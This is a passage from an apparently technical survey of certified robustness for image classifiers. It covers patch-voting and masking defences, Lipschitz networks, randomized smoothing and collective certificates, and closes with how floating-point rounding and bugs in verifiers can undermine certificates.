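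For a simple vote count, no test that uses only the votes can improve on the position-by-position test. An image fails that test when, at some position, the correct class leads a rival by no more than |R(l)| among the untouched votes. If every pixel in a patch at that position differs from the one it covers, each affected ablation differs from every ablation of the clean image. Another base classifier could therefore cast the same votes on the clean image but vote for the rival on every affected ablation, in which case the rival ties or beats the correct class under attack.

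A test based on votes alone must give both base classifiers the same result, and since one of them is vulnerable, a sound test cannot certify either. Such a test could improve only on exact ties, which a known tie rule might settle in favour of the correct class. To certify more images from the same vote count, a verifier would need the weights to determine how the patch can actually change the affected votes.

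### All the votes in one pass

Column voting runs the base classifier once per band, while BagCert needs only one forward pass because each position in its output grid depends on only a small window of the image.

The layers determine the size of that window. A 3 by 3 convolution combines each position with its immediate neighbours, which widens the window by two pixels. A 1 by 1 convolution combines different features at the same position, so it leaves the window unchanged. Metzen and Yatsura start from a standard ResNet and replace most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions. A path with three 3 by 3 convolutions has a window 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 pixels wide.

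The formula for blocks then gives the number of affected votes, with the window in place of the block. In the five CIFAR-10 versions of BagCert, the number of outputs that a 5 by 5 patch affects ranges from 81 with 5-pixel windows to 289 with 13-pixel windows. A wider window bases each vote on more information but lets the attacker affect more votes.

Small windows are not enough by themselves. An ordinary convolutional network also averages local scores to get its answer. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) examined these scores in a ResNet-50 attacked with patches that covered 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack raised the share of local outputs that favoured a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of images. The patch reached many outputs through their large receptive fields, and it also produced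 extremely high local scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

If scores are unlimited, an attacker who controls a single output can change the prediction. Suppose 1,023 of 1,024 outputs each favour the correct class by one point. The attacker wins by making the remaining output favour a rival by 2,000 points. Counting the affected outputs therefore can't certify the prediction on its own, so every structural defence of this kind has to limit how much each output can contribute.

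BagCert passes each local score through a step function, which turns it into a vote of 0 or 1. A step function is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Metzen and Yatsura therefore use the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve of similar shape, on the backward pass.

Another option is to clip the scores to a fixed range, as the defence Clipped BagNet (2020) does. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which uses clipping to protect object detectors, explains that you can then find the lowest total a class can have under attack simply by setting the affected values to zero and adding up the rest.

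PatchGuard instead looks for clusters of suspiciously large values and removes them. An attacker has to choose between large values, which the defence removes, and small ones, which have too little effect. However, the defender must fix the size of the removed region in advance. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) points out that PatchGuard gives no guarantee against any patch larger than that region.

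### Agreement under every pair of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides only a small part of the image, whereas voting defences hide most of it. The paper's proof works for any classifier, whatever its receptive field.

PatchCleanser needs a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch lies. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, masks of width p + s − 1 are wide enough to guarantee this for a patch of width p. For example, on a 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch, six masks along each axis need a spacing of 33 pixels and a width of 64. Each of the 36 masks then hides about 8% of the image.

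A clean image earns a certificate if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. For 36 masks, that means 666 different predictions. When an image of unknown origin arrives, the defence proceeds as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree, it returns that label.
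3. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

This procedure cannot return a wrong label for a patched version of a certified image. Some mask covers the whole patch, and with that mask applied, the patched image is identical to the clean one. The classifier therefore labels it correctly, so the first-step predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label.

When the second step adds the mask that hides the patch to a mask that produced a wrong minority label, the result is a clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly. This label disagrees with the minority label, so the minority label fails the check.

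The third step could return a wrong label only if the majority were wrong. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so it would then be in the minority, and the second step would have checked it. With the patch hidden, every second mask also gives the correct label, so the procedure would already have returned it.

The proof uses only pairs that include the mask hiding the patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in an image, uses this fact to record separately for each mask whether patches beneath it can succeed. An object can therefore have a guarantee against patches in some places but not others. *CertMask* (2025) replaces the two rounds with a single set of masks that covers every patch position several times (six in its experiments), so the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than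 its square.

Agreement is stricter than a majority vote because a single wrong label among the 666 prevents the image from being certified, while a voting defence can tolerate many wrong votes. Voting defences can also, in principle, certify an image that already carries a successful patch, which mask agreement cannot. However, Zhou and colleagues note in their work on MRCert that voting defences are less accurate on clean images.

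### Later refinements

Later work certifies more with the same kind of counting, mostly by combining several counts or changing what the certificate guarantees. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes MajorCert, which holds three separate votes over rows, columns and blocks. The final answer is the class that wins the most votes of the three.

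For every patch position, MajorCert lists the classes that could win each vote under attack, then checks that every combination of these winners gives the same final answer. Suppose a patch near the top can overturn only the row vote, and a patch near the left edge only the column vote. Neither vote can be certified on its own, but at least two of the three votes survive at every position, so MajorCert certifies the image. If one patch position could change the row winner from B to A and the block winner from B to C, the votes might split three ways, and MajorCert would not certify the image.

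On CIFAR-10, MajorCert improved modestly on PatchGuard, certifying 0.6 points more against 5 by 5 patches and 1.4 points more against 2 by 2 patches.

CrossCert (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs a masking defence and a voting defence side by side and issues a warning when their answers differ. If both certify an image with the same label, no patch can change either answer, so the system returns the right label and never raises a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this certificate "unwavering". If only one defence certifies the image and both give it the same label without a patch, a patch may still fool the uncertified defence, but the two answers will then differ and trigger the warning.

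CrossCert can also guarantee a warning for some images that neither defence certifies. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels that an attacker might get from each defence. If the two lists share no label for any position, no single patch can make both defences output the same wrong label.

The full CrossCert system required a small change to PatchCleanser. The original procedure sometimes doesn't return a correct, certified label until its last step, which can also return labels without any guarantee. The revised version tries second masks with every first mask, including those that gave the majority label. Certified images therefore never reach the last step, so CrossCert can treat any answer from that step as a reason for a warning.

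Other systems return a list of suggestions rather than one answer. A shopping app that identifies products from photographs may show the five best matches, and a useful guarantee is that the right product stays among them. CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, certifies this property for voting defences.

Earlier methods compared the correct class with each rival separately, each time giving the rival all the affected votes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with 17 votes, of which 9 go to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat". A patch can affect three of the panda votes, which leaves 6 untouched. Either dog or cat could then rise to 7, so the earlier methods cannot guarantee panda a place in the top two. But raising both rivals to 6 would take four votes, and the attacker can reassign only three, so panda is certain to stay in the top two.

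CostCert computes this cost for any length of list. Let a_y be the number of untouched votes for the correct class, and a_(1), a_(2) and so on the untouched votes of its rivals, from the highest down. With Δ for the largest number of votes that a patch can affect, the correct class stays in the top k if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\; a_y - a_{(j)}\big) \;>\; \Delta \quad \text{for every patch position.}$$

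For k = 1, this is essentially BagCert's test. Zhou and colleagues compared CostCert with a version of PatchGuard that removes no values and also checks each patch position separately. The two certified the same share of images when the answer was a single class, but CostCert did better with longer lists and larger patches. With 19-pixel columns on a 224-pixel image, a patch 96 pixels wide affects 114 votes and leaves 110 untouched. Even if the correct class wins all 110, each rival can reach 114 under pairwise comparison, which therefore certifies no image for any useful length of list. But an attacker would need up to 550 votes to push the correct class out of the top five. For lists of five or ten, CostCert still certified between 30% and 57% of test images at this patch size, depending on the dataset.

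The same approach does not work for masking defences, because their proof depends on complete agreement on one label and has no count that could be divided among several rival labels.

### The price of hiding pixels

All of these defences withhold information from their classifiers. Keeping only a 4-pixel column hides seven eighths of a CIFAR-10 image, and keeping only a 19-pixel column hides more than nine tenths of a 224-pixel image. In their PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues object that small receptive fields, which limit the attacker's influence, also limit the information available for each vote. They put the best clean accuracy of earlier certified patch defences on ImageNet at about 55%, compared with 80% to 90% for undefended classifiers.

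The result can still hold when many individual votes are wrong, though. With 32 columns and a required margin of 16, an image is safe if the correct class gets 19 votes and the 13 wrong votes are scattered enough that no rival gets more than 2.

Training also recovers some of the loss. Levine and Feizi train their base classifier on ablations from the start, with a new random column position for each batch. Metzen and Yatsura go further and train BagCert directly for a large vote margin. For N outputs, their loss is

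$$\mathcal{L} = -\min\left( \min_{k \neq y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_u \left( v_{u,y} - v_{u,k} \right),\; M \right), \qquad M = \frac{2R}{N},$$

where R is the largest number of affected outputs that the network should withstand. Once the margin reaches M, a further increase brings no reward. With M = 0.5 and 1,024 outputs, R is 256, or a 16 by 16 area of the output grid. A 10 by 10 patch affects exactly that many outputs when the windows are 7 pixels wide, and this version of BagCert still certified a meaningful share of images against patches of that size. Like the certified training used with bound propagation, this loss aims at the certificate itself, but it needs only the votes and no bounds on the inner layers.

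A better base classifier can help more. Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's voting and certificate but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring positions, so it must process all the hidden pixels. A transformer divides the image into square tiles, relates every tile to every other in each layer, and can omit tiles that are completely hidden. On single columns of ImageNet pictures, a small transformer was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than a ResNet of similar size.

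Salman and colleagues then widened the columns from 19 to 37 pixels without retraining the network. The certificates remain valid because the theorem holds for any column width. The wider columns raise the margin required against a 32-pixel patch from 100 to 136 votes out of 224. Certified accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the votes became more reliable. Clean accuracy rose to 73%, which is three points below an undefended ResNet-50 and almost nine points below the same transformer without the defence.

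Masking defences have less accuracy to recover, since even two masks leave most of the image visible. Training on partly hidden images is also compatible with their proof. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) masks every training image but leaves PatchCleanser's inference and certification unchanged, so the guarantee still applies to the retrained classifier.

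No training method can recover information that is missing from the visible pixels. A two-pixel column, the best width that Levine and Feizi found for MNIST, shows only a small part of a handwritten digit. That is probably why they certified only 52% of digits against 5 by 5 patches, whereas Chiang and colleagues had already certified 60% with interval bounds.

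## The case for combining structure with bounds

Structural proofs use none of the learned weights, bound-propagation proofs use all of them, and other methods rely on partial information about them. Proofs for Lipschitz networks need one number per layer. Randomized smoothing relies on how the network classifies noisy copies of the image, without inspecting the weights. True hybrids start from a dependency map and use computed bounds to limit what the attacker can do inside it. Each of these methods adds a drawback or an assumption of its own.

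### One number for the whole network

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a score f has constant K, then any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; K\, \lVert x - x' \rVert_2.$$

The double bars stand for l2 (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. With an l2 budget of 1, an attacker can change one colour value by all 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each.

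Take a classifier with two classes that answers according to the sign of f(x). To change the answer, the attacker has to bring the score to zero, which means changing it by |f(x)|. A change of length r in the input moves the score by at most Kr, so r must be at least |f(x)|/K. The answer is therefore certain within the radius

$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

With more than two classes, the score margin replaces f(x). If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, the margin between two scores has a constant of at most √2 L, because one score can rise while the other falls. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, therefore gives the radius as the margin divided by √2 L. If L is known in advance, computing the radius takes only one ordinary forward pass.

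The hard part is finding a useful L. In l2 distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the greatest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU has constant 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the constants of all layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant. This is in effect a form of bound propagation that keeps one number per layer, whereas IBP keeps two per neuron.

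The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 10 × 10 = 100, so the certified radius is 100 times too small. On ordinary networks, Li and colleagues rank this bound as even looser than IBP.

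A large margin does not guarantee robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary ResNet's margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input, solve the problem of mismatched directions. Such a matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so

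$$\lVert W(x - x') \rVert_2^2 = (x-x')^\top W^\top W (x-x') = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2.$$

An orthogonal layer neither stretches nor shrinks any direction, so the alignment between layers doesn't matter. The axis-aligned boxes around Durand's rotating square grow at every step, but a circle around the square can stay the same size because each rotation is orthogonal.

This analysis also works on the two-neuron network on which CROWN failed. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so its matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix. Adding the two ReLUs contributes another factor of √2, so the rival's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. The margin at x = 0 is 2.5, which certifies a radius of 1.25. This certificate is exact, because the nearest input at which the scores tie is x₁ = 1.25, x₂ = 0, and it requires no splitting into cases. However, the certified disc does not cover all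 of the earlier box, whose corners lie just outside it at a distance of 1.41.

### A constraint on the weights

Developers can build a network entirely from layers with Lipschitz constant 1. One common technique computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. The layer then has constant 1 whatever the parameter values, which seems very similar to the property behind BagCert's dependency map.

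The Lipschitz certificate only partly resembles BagCert's dependency map, because it requires training to keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Replacing one of them with an arbitrary matrix would invalidate the certificate but leave the dependency map unchanged.

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to train orthogonal weight matrices. The first penalises the difference between WᵀW and I, which pulls each matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula of the kind just described, which requires evaluating the formula and differentiating through it for every layer throughout training. The third restricts the optimiser to moving from one orthogonal matrix to another.

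The Lipschitz constraint alone does not produce useful certificates. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 that was trained without regard to margins would have valid certificates, but their radii would be close to zero. The training loss therefore has to include a margin, typically √2 Lε for a target radius ε.

### LipNeXt

The expense of keeping matrices orthogonal had long kept Lipschitz networks small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion parameters by restricting the optimiser to orthogonal matrices. Each update of a weight matrix W works as follows:

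1. The optimiser computes the usual gradient and removes the part that would break orthogonality.
2. It turns the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and replaces W with W exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on. Since the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), its inverse, exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is the new W.
3. To save time, it cuts the series short. When the norm of A is below 0.05, it stops after A²/2, and only for norms of 1 or more does it compute the full exponential.

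This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The shortcut relies on the small learning rates that large networks need anyway. For a rotation in a plane, stopping the series after the A²/2 term stretches distances by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors could accumulate over many updates, so the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

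Convolutions needed a different solution, as a small example shows. Suppose a one-dimensional convolution has two weights, a and b, and must preserve all distances. A single 1 among zeros becomes the pair a, b, so a² + b² = 1. Two adjacent 1s, which have squared length 2, become a, a + b, b, which has squared length 2a² + 2b² + 2ab = 2 + 2ab. This must also equal 2, so ab = 0 and one of the weights must be zero. The convolution can therefore only shift the signal and perhaps flip its sign. Hu and colleagues give the corresponding result for two-dimensional convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges of the image.

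LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. An orthogonal matrix mixes the features at every position. The network then shifts a quarter of them by one step, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and reverses the mixing. After that, it applies another orthogonal matrix and a nonlinearity that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features. Unlike ReLU, the absolute value preserves the length of its input. The shifts have no learned weights, but removing them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

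The table shows percentages on ImageNet, with separately trained LipNeXt models for the two l2 radii. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 | Clean, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3 | 40.7 |
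| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

At radius 1, the improvement over LiResNet is large. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters as the best BRONet but certifies only half a point more, although BRONet was also trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model. Increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters gained about one point at either radius.

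Hu and colleagues also studied scaling on 400 ImageNet classes. Making the networks four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. Training remained practical. An epoch of the billion-parameter LipNeXt model took 8.9 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt can train in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's convolutions require a more computationally demanding number format.

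The constraint lowers accuracy and limits the choice of architecture. Even at the smaller radius, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is far below the 80% to 90% of undefended ImageNet classifiers. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies parts of the input by each other and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii. Column voting, in contrast, can use an ordinary vision transformer as its base classifier.

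### Noise instead of weights

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz guarantee for any base classifier, including one whose weights are secret. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that the base classifier f chooses most often:

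$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. If the attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud also moves by δ, and when δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The proof uses no other information about the base classifier, so it must hold for the worst classifier consistent with that share.

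Cohen and colleagues show that the worst base classifier divides the space with a flat cut perpendicular to δ, placing class A on the side that the cloud moves away from. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After the move, class A keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma} \right),$$

which is more than half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For more than two classes, with p_B the share of the runner-up, the radius is

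$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \Big).$$

With σ = 0.5 and two classes, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% certifies 1.16.

The formula for R is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to any class's share gives a function of the image with constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such functions has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. The constant comes from the noise in smoothing, and from restrictions on the weights in LipNeXt.

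Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a radius larger than R from the shares alone, because the flat-cut classifier has the same shares and fails just beyond R. Vote counting has a similar limit. In both cases, a better certificate would require some knowledge of the base classifier's internal workings.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier, which has to recognise very noisy images. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the input by an l2 distance of about 194, while certified radii are around 1. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

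### A certificate from samples

The proof needs p_A, which no one can compute exactly for a neural network. The verifier instead classifies many random copies and calculates a lower limit for p_A that holds with high confidence. The certificate is therefore statistical, and there is a small probability, which the user chooses, that the sample is misleading and the stated radius is too large. Column voting avoids this risk because it counts every vote.

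The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose all 1,950 noisy copies receive the same label, and the user accepts a failure probability of 0.1%. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.001^(1/1950), or about 0.9965, so the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.35. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, the radius could reach 1.91.

Hu and colleagues object that even a failure rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it requires many more samples. The sampling required is a real problem, but the failure rate is a smaller one. In the example with 1,950 copies, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 1.35 to 1.23 with the same number of samples. Sampling still cannot give an absolute guarantee to users who insist on one.

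In return, smoothing certifies more images. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 37% certified accuracy with a ResNet in 2019, while LipNeXt reached 22.4% in 2026. At radius 0.14 (almost exactly 36/255), Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% for smoothing, about 15 points more than LipNeXt. These figures come from different networks, and Hu and colleagues note that smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. In the comparison at 0.14, smoothing used 2,000 forward passes per image, while LipNeXt needs one.

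Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this computation by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, applies a quick check to a single noisy copy. They tune its strictness on a set of unlabelled images so that, averaged over future images, the check approves a prediction that an attack has changed at most 5% of the time. Certification then takes one forward pass, or 51 including those that choose the label. The check approves 56.1% of images, while full smoothing certifies 70.1%. The guarantee holds only on average, so an approval is not a certificate in the sense of a proof for a particular image.

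### Computed bounds for the affected votes

Lipschitz networks and smoothing replace both a dependency map and detailed bounds with a single constant. A hybrid can keep the map and add the bounds. BagCert assumes that every vote the patch can affect goes to the rival class. Metzen and Yatsura, who proposed BagCert, call this assumption "trivial" and suggest that IBP could replace it.

To see how this would work, let d_u be a proven lower bound on the difference v_{u,y} − v_{u,k} at output u when the patch is at position l. The correct class y beats rival k if

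$$\sum_{u \notin R(l)} \left( v_{u,y} - v_{u,k} \right) \;+\; \sum_{u \in R(l)} d_u \;>\; 0 \quad \text{for every position } l.$$

BagCert sets every d_u to −1. If interval bounds prove that an output votes for y and not for k whatever the patch contains, its d_u becomes +1. In the version where a patch affects 121 votes, the correct class needs a lead of more than 121 among the remaining votes without these bounds. If the bounds secured 40 of the affected votes, a lead of more than 41 would be enough, because each secured vote lowers the required lead by 2. The outputs most likely to be secured are those whose windows overlap the patch at only one edge or corner.

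Metzen and Yatsura left this idea to future work, and it faces considerable obstacles. The bounds depend on where the patch lies, so a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image requires 784 sets of bounds instead of one forward pass, although each set covers only the affected outputs. Every patch pixel can also take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the intervals much wider than a change of a few brightness levels would. Without certified training, the bounds might guarantee very few votes. The certificate would also depend on the network's weights.

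### One attack on many predictions

Some certificates already combine locality with computed bounds for networks that make many predictions from one input. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, study graphs in which each node receives a label, such as a network of scientific papers linked by citations. An attacker can change a limited number of the nodes' attributes and tries to corrupt as many labels as possible.

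An attacker has one budget and must attack every node through the same altered graph. Certifying each node separately and counting the successes is too pessimistic because it allows a different altered graph for each node. A prediction from a two-layer graph network depends only on nodes at most two links away, so changes in one neighbourhood do not affect predictions elsewhere.

The collective certificate starts from an existing certificate for each node n, which supplies p_n, the smallest number of changes that it cannot rule out as harmful. Let b_m be the number of changes at node m, r the total budget and N(n) the receptive field of node n. The variable t_n is 1 if the attack might succeed against n, and 0 otherwise. The verifier then solves

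$$\max_{b,\,t}\; \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in N(n)} b_m \ge p_n t_n \ \text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r.$$

All predictions beyond this maximum are safe. Suppose three nodes have separate neighbourhoods, each has p_n = 4, and the attacker can make six changes. None of the nodes has an individual certificate against six changes, but changing two of the labels would take eight, so at least two of the three labels are certain to survive.

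Receptive fields are the structural half of this proof. The values p_n can come from randomized smoothing or from linear relaxations of the network's weights. Schuchardt and colleagues tried both on Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes. With smoothing, the average certified number of attribute deletions rose from 7 to 352. With relaxations, the average certified number of additions rose from 17 to 971, under a limit of 21 additions per node. Once the individual certificates were available, each collective certificate took less than half a second on Citeseer and more than five minutes on PubMed, a graph with almost 20,000 nodes.

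These times depend on a further approximation. Solving the problem exactly, with whole numbers of changes, is too slow for large graphs, so the verifier lets the attacker make fractional changes. This can only help the attacker, so the certificate remains sound.

The gains are large partly because the collective certificate guarantees only how many labels stay unchanged under attack, not which ones. It does not make any single prediction safer, since an attacker who targets one node can still use the whole budget in its neighbourhood. The method therefore suits an overall statistic, such as the share of correct labels in a graph, better than a decision that depends on one label.

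The advantage of locality also depends on receptive fields that the attacker cannot enlarge. If the attacker may add links, any two nodes can become neighbours, so every prediction might depend on the whole graph and the advantage is lost. It is also lost in a network where every output formally depends on every input, even if most of the influence is weak.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) handles weak dependence by using a separate noise distribution for each output. For example, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene could add little noise near a given pixel and much more far from it. If the pixel's label is stable under the heavier noise, the certificate tolerates larger changes in those distant regions. The method includes the earlier collective guarantees as a special case and does not require strict receptive fields. But outputs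 with different noise distributions cannot share samples, so the method needs more sampling, which is already the main computational burden of smoothing.

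## What each kind of certificate asks you to trust

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical description of a system, so it holds for the real system only if the description is accurate. For bound propagation, the description consists of the network's exact weights, the operations that combine them and, in most tools, real-number arithmetic. The verifier must also be free of bugs. A structural certificate requires far fewer assumptions about the network but more about its surroundings, such as the size of the patch, how the program hides pixels, and whether an untouched view always gets the same vote.

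### Rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

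Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break verified results on ordinary trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer optimiser. They darkened a certified image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, and found the allowed input with the smallest margin. Then they made random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until rounding pushed the margin below zero. They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five standard implementations of the same convolution, and broke 82 of the 320 results. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

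The attack works only on images at the edge of what the verifier can certify. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images, but its bounds were too loose to certify any of the darkened ones, so the attack failed. Loose bounds don't protect CROWN when the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network for which CROWN issued a false certificate, because CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active, while the running program computes them one at a time and rounds differently.

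In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used rounding to build backdoors. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above and switches the network to wrong answers when the result indicates a particular computing environment. One such MNIST network had a test accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another was sensitive to the order of additions. Running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, it had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images singly and 98.11% in batches of ten.

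Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, on these networks. All ten detected the easiest of three order-based backdoors but missed the hardest one and the precision backdoor. However, the hardest order-based backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not account for rounding errors in the deployed network, because it would only describe the theoretical network more accurately. Interval bounds cover the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed program, but on parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run. Another solution is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed numbers, spaced coarsely enough that rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error completely.

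This is a more serious problem for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it passed verification than for developers who verify a network they trained themselves. Those developers mainly have to worry about inputs with almost no margin.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong because its code has a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice because when nobody can find an attack on a certified image, the certificate may be correct or the attack may just be hard to find.

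Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs close to the edge of the allowed region, while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that survived strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each. In two networks they examined, the planted inputs differed on average by less than 0.001 per input value from a point the network classified correctly, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

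Any certificate for one of these cases is false. On a network with nine of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, each certified all nine in one of its two modes. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling, a layer that averages small windows of values, was correct only for windows that lie side by side without overlaps or gaps. For other windows, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Because both verifiers used the same library, their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

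The 2023 version of Marabou, a separately developed verifier, falsely certified all the planted cases on one network with tanh activations, and 90% and 100% of them on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect that the fault lies in its connection to an external optimiser, but they have not found the cause. At the 2023 competition, Marabou had reported verifying every instance in a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute the result at the time, but the organisers later established that it was unsound.

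None of the tools issued a false certificate on the plain convolutional or fully connected networks. The bugs appeared with less common layers, each of which needs its own bounding code.

The annual competition has since adopted the idea. In the 2025 edition, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). That makes false proofs easy to spot, but a tool tuned to the benchmark could avoid them by never answering "verified". The original benchmark guards against this by mixing in ordinary instances, and several tools verified 14 instances of the 2026 version.

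### When contradictory answers both count as correct

A claim that a property fails is easy to check by running the network on the proposed counterexample. The competition therefore requires a tool that claims a violation to prove it. But rounding complicates the check, and earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance.

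Suppose a network computes 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output is never negative. One tool could correctly prove this. But if the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, another tool could submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, since the output there is −0.00005. The judges would have to accept both answers, because the tolerance allows inputs slightly above 1.

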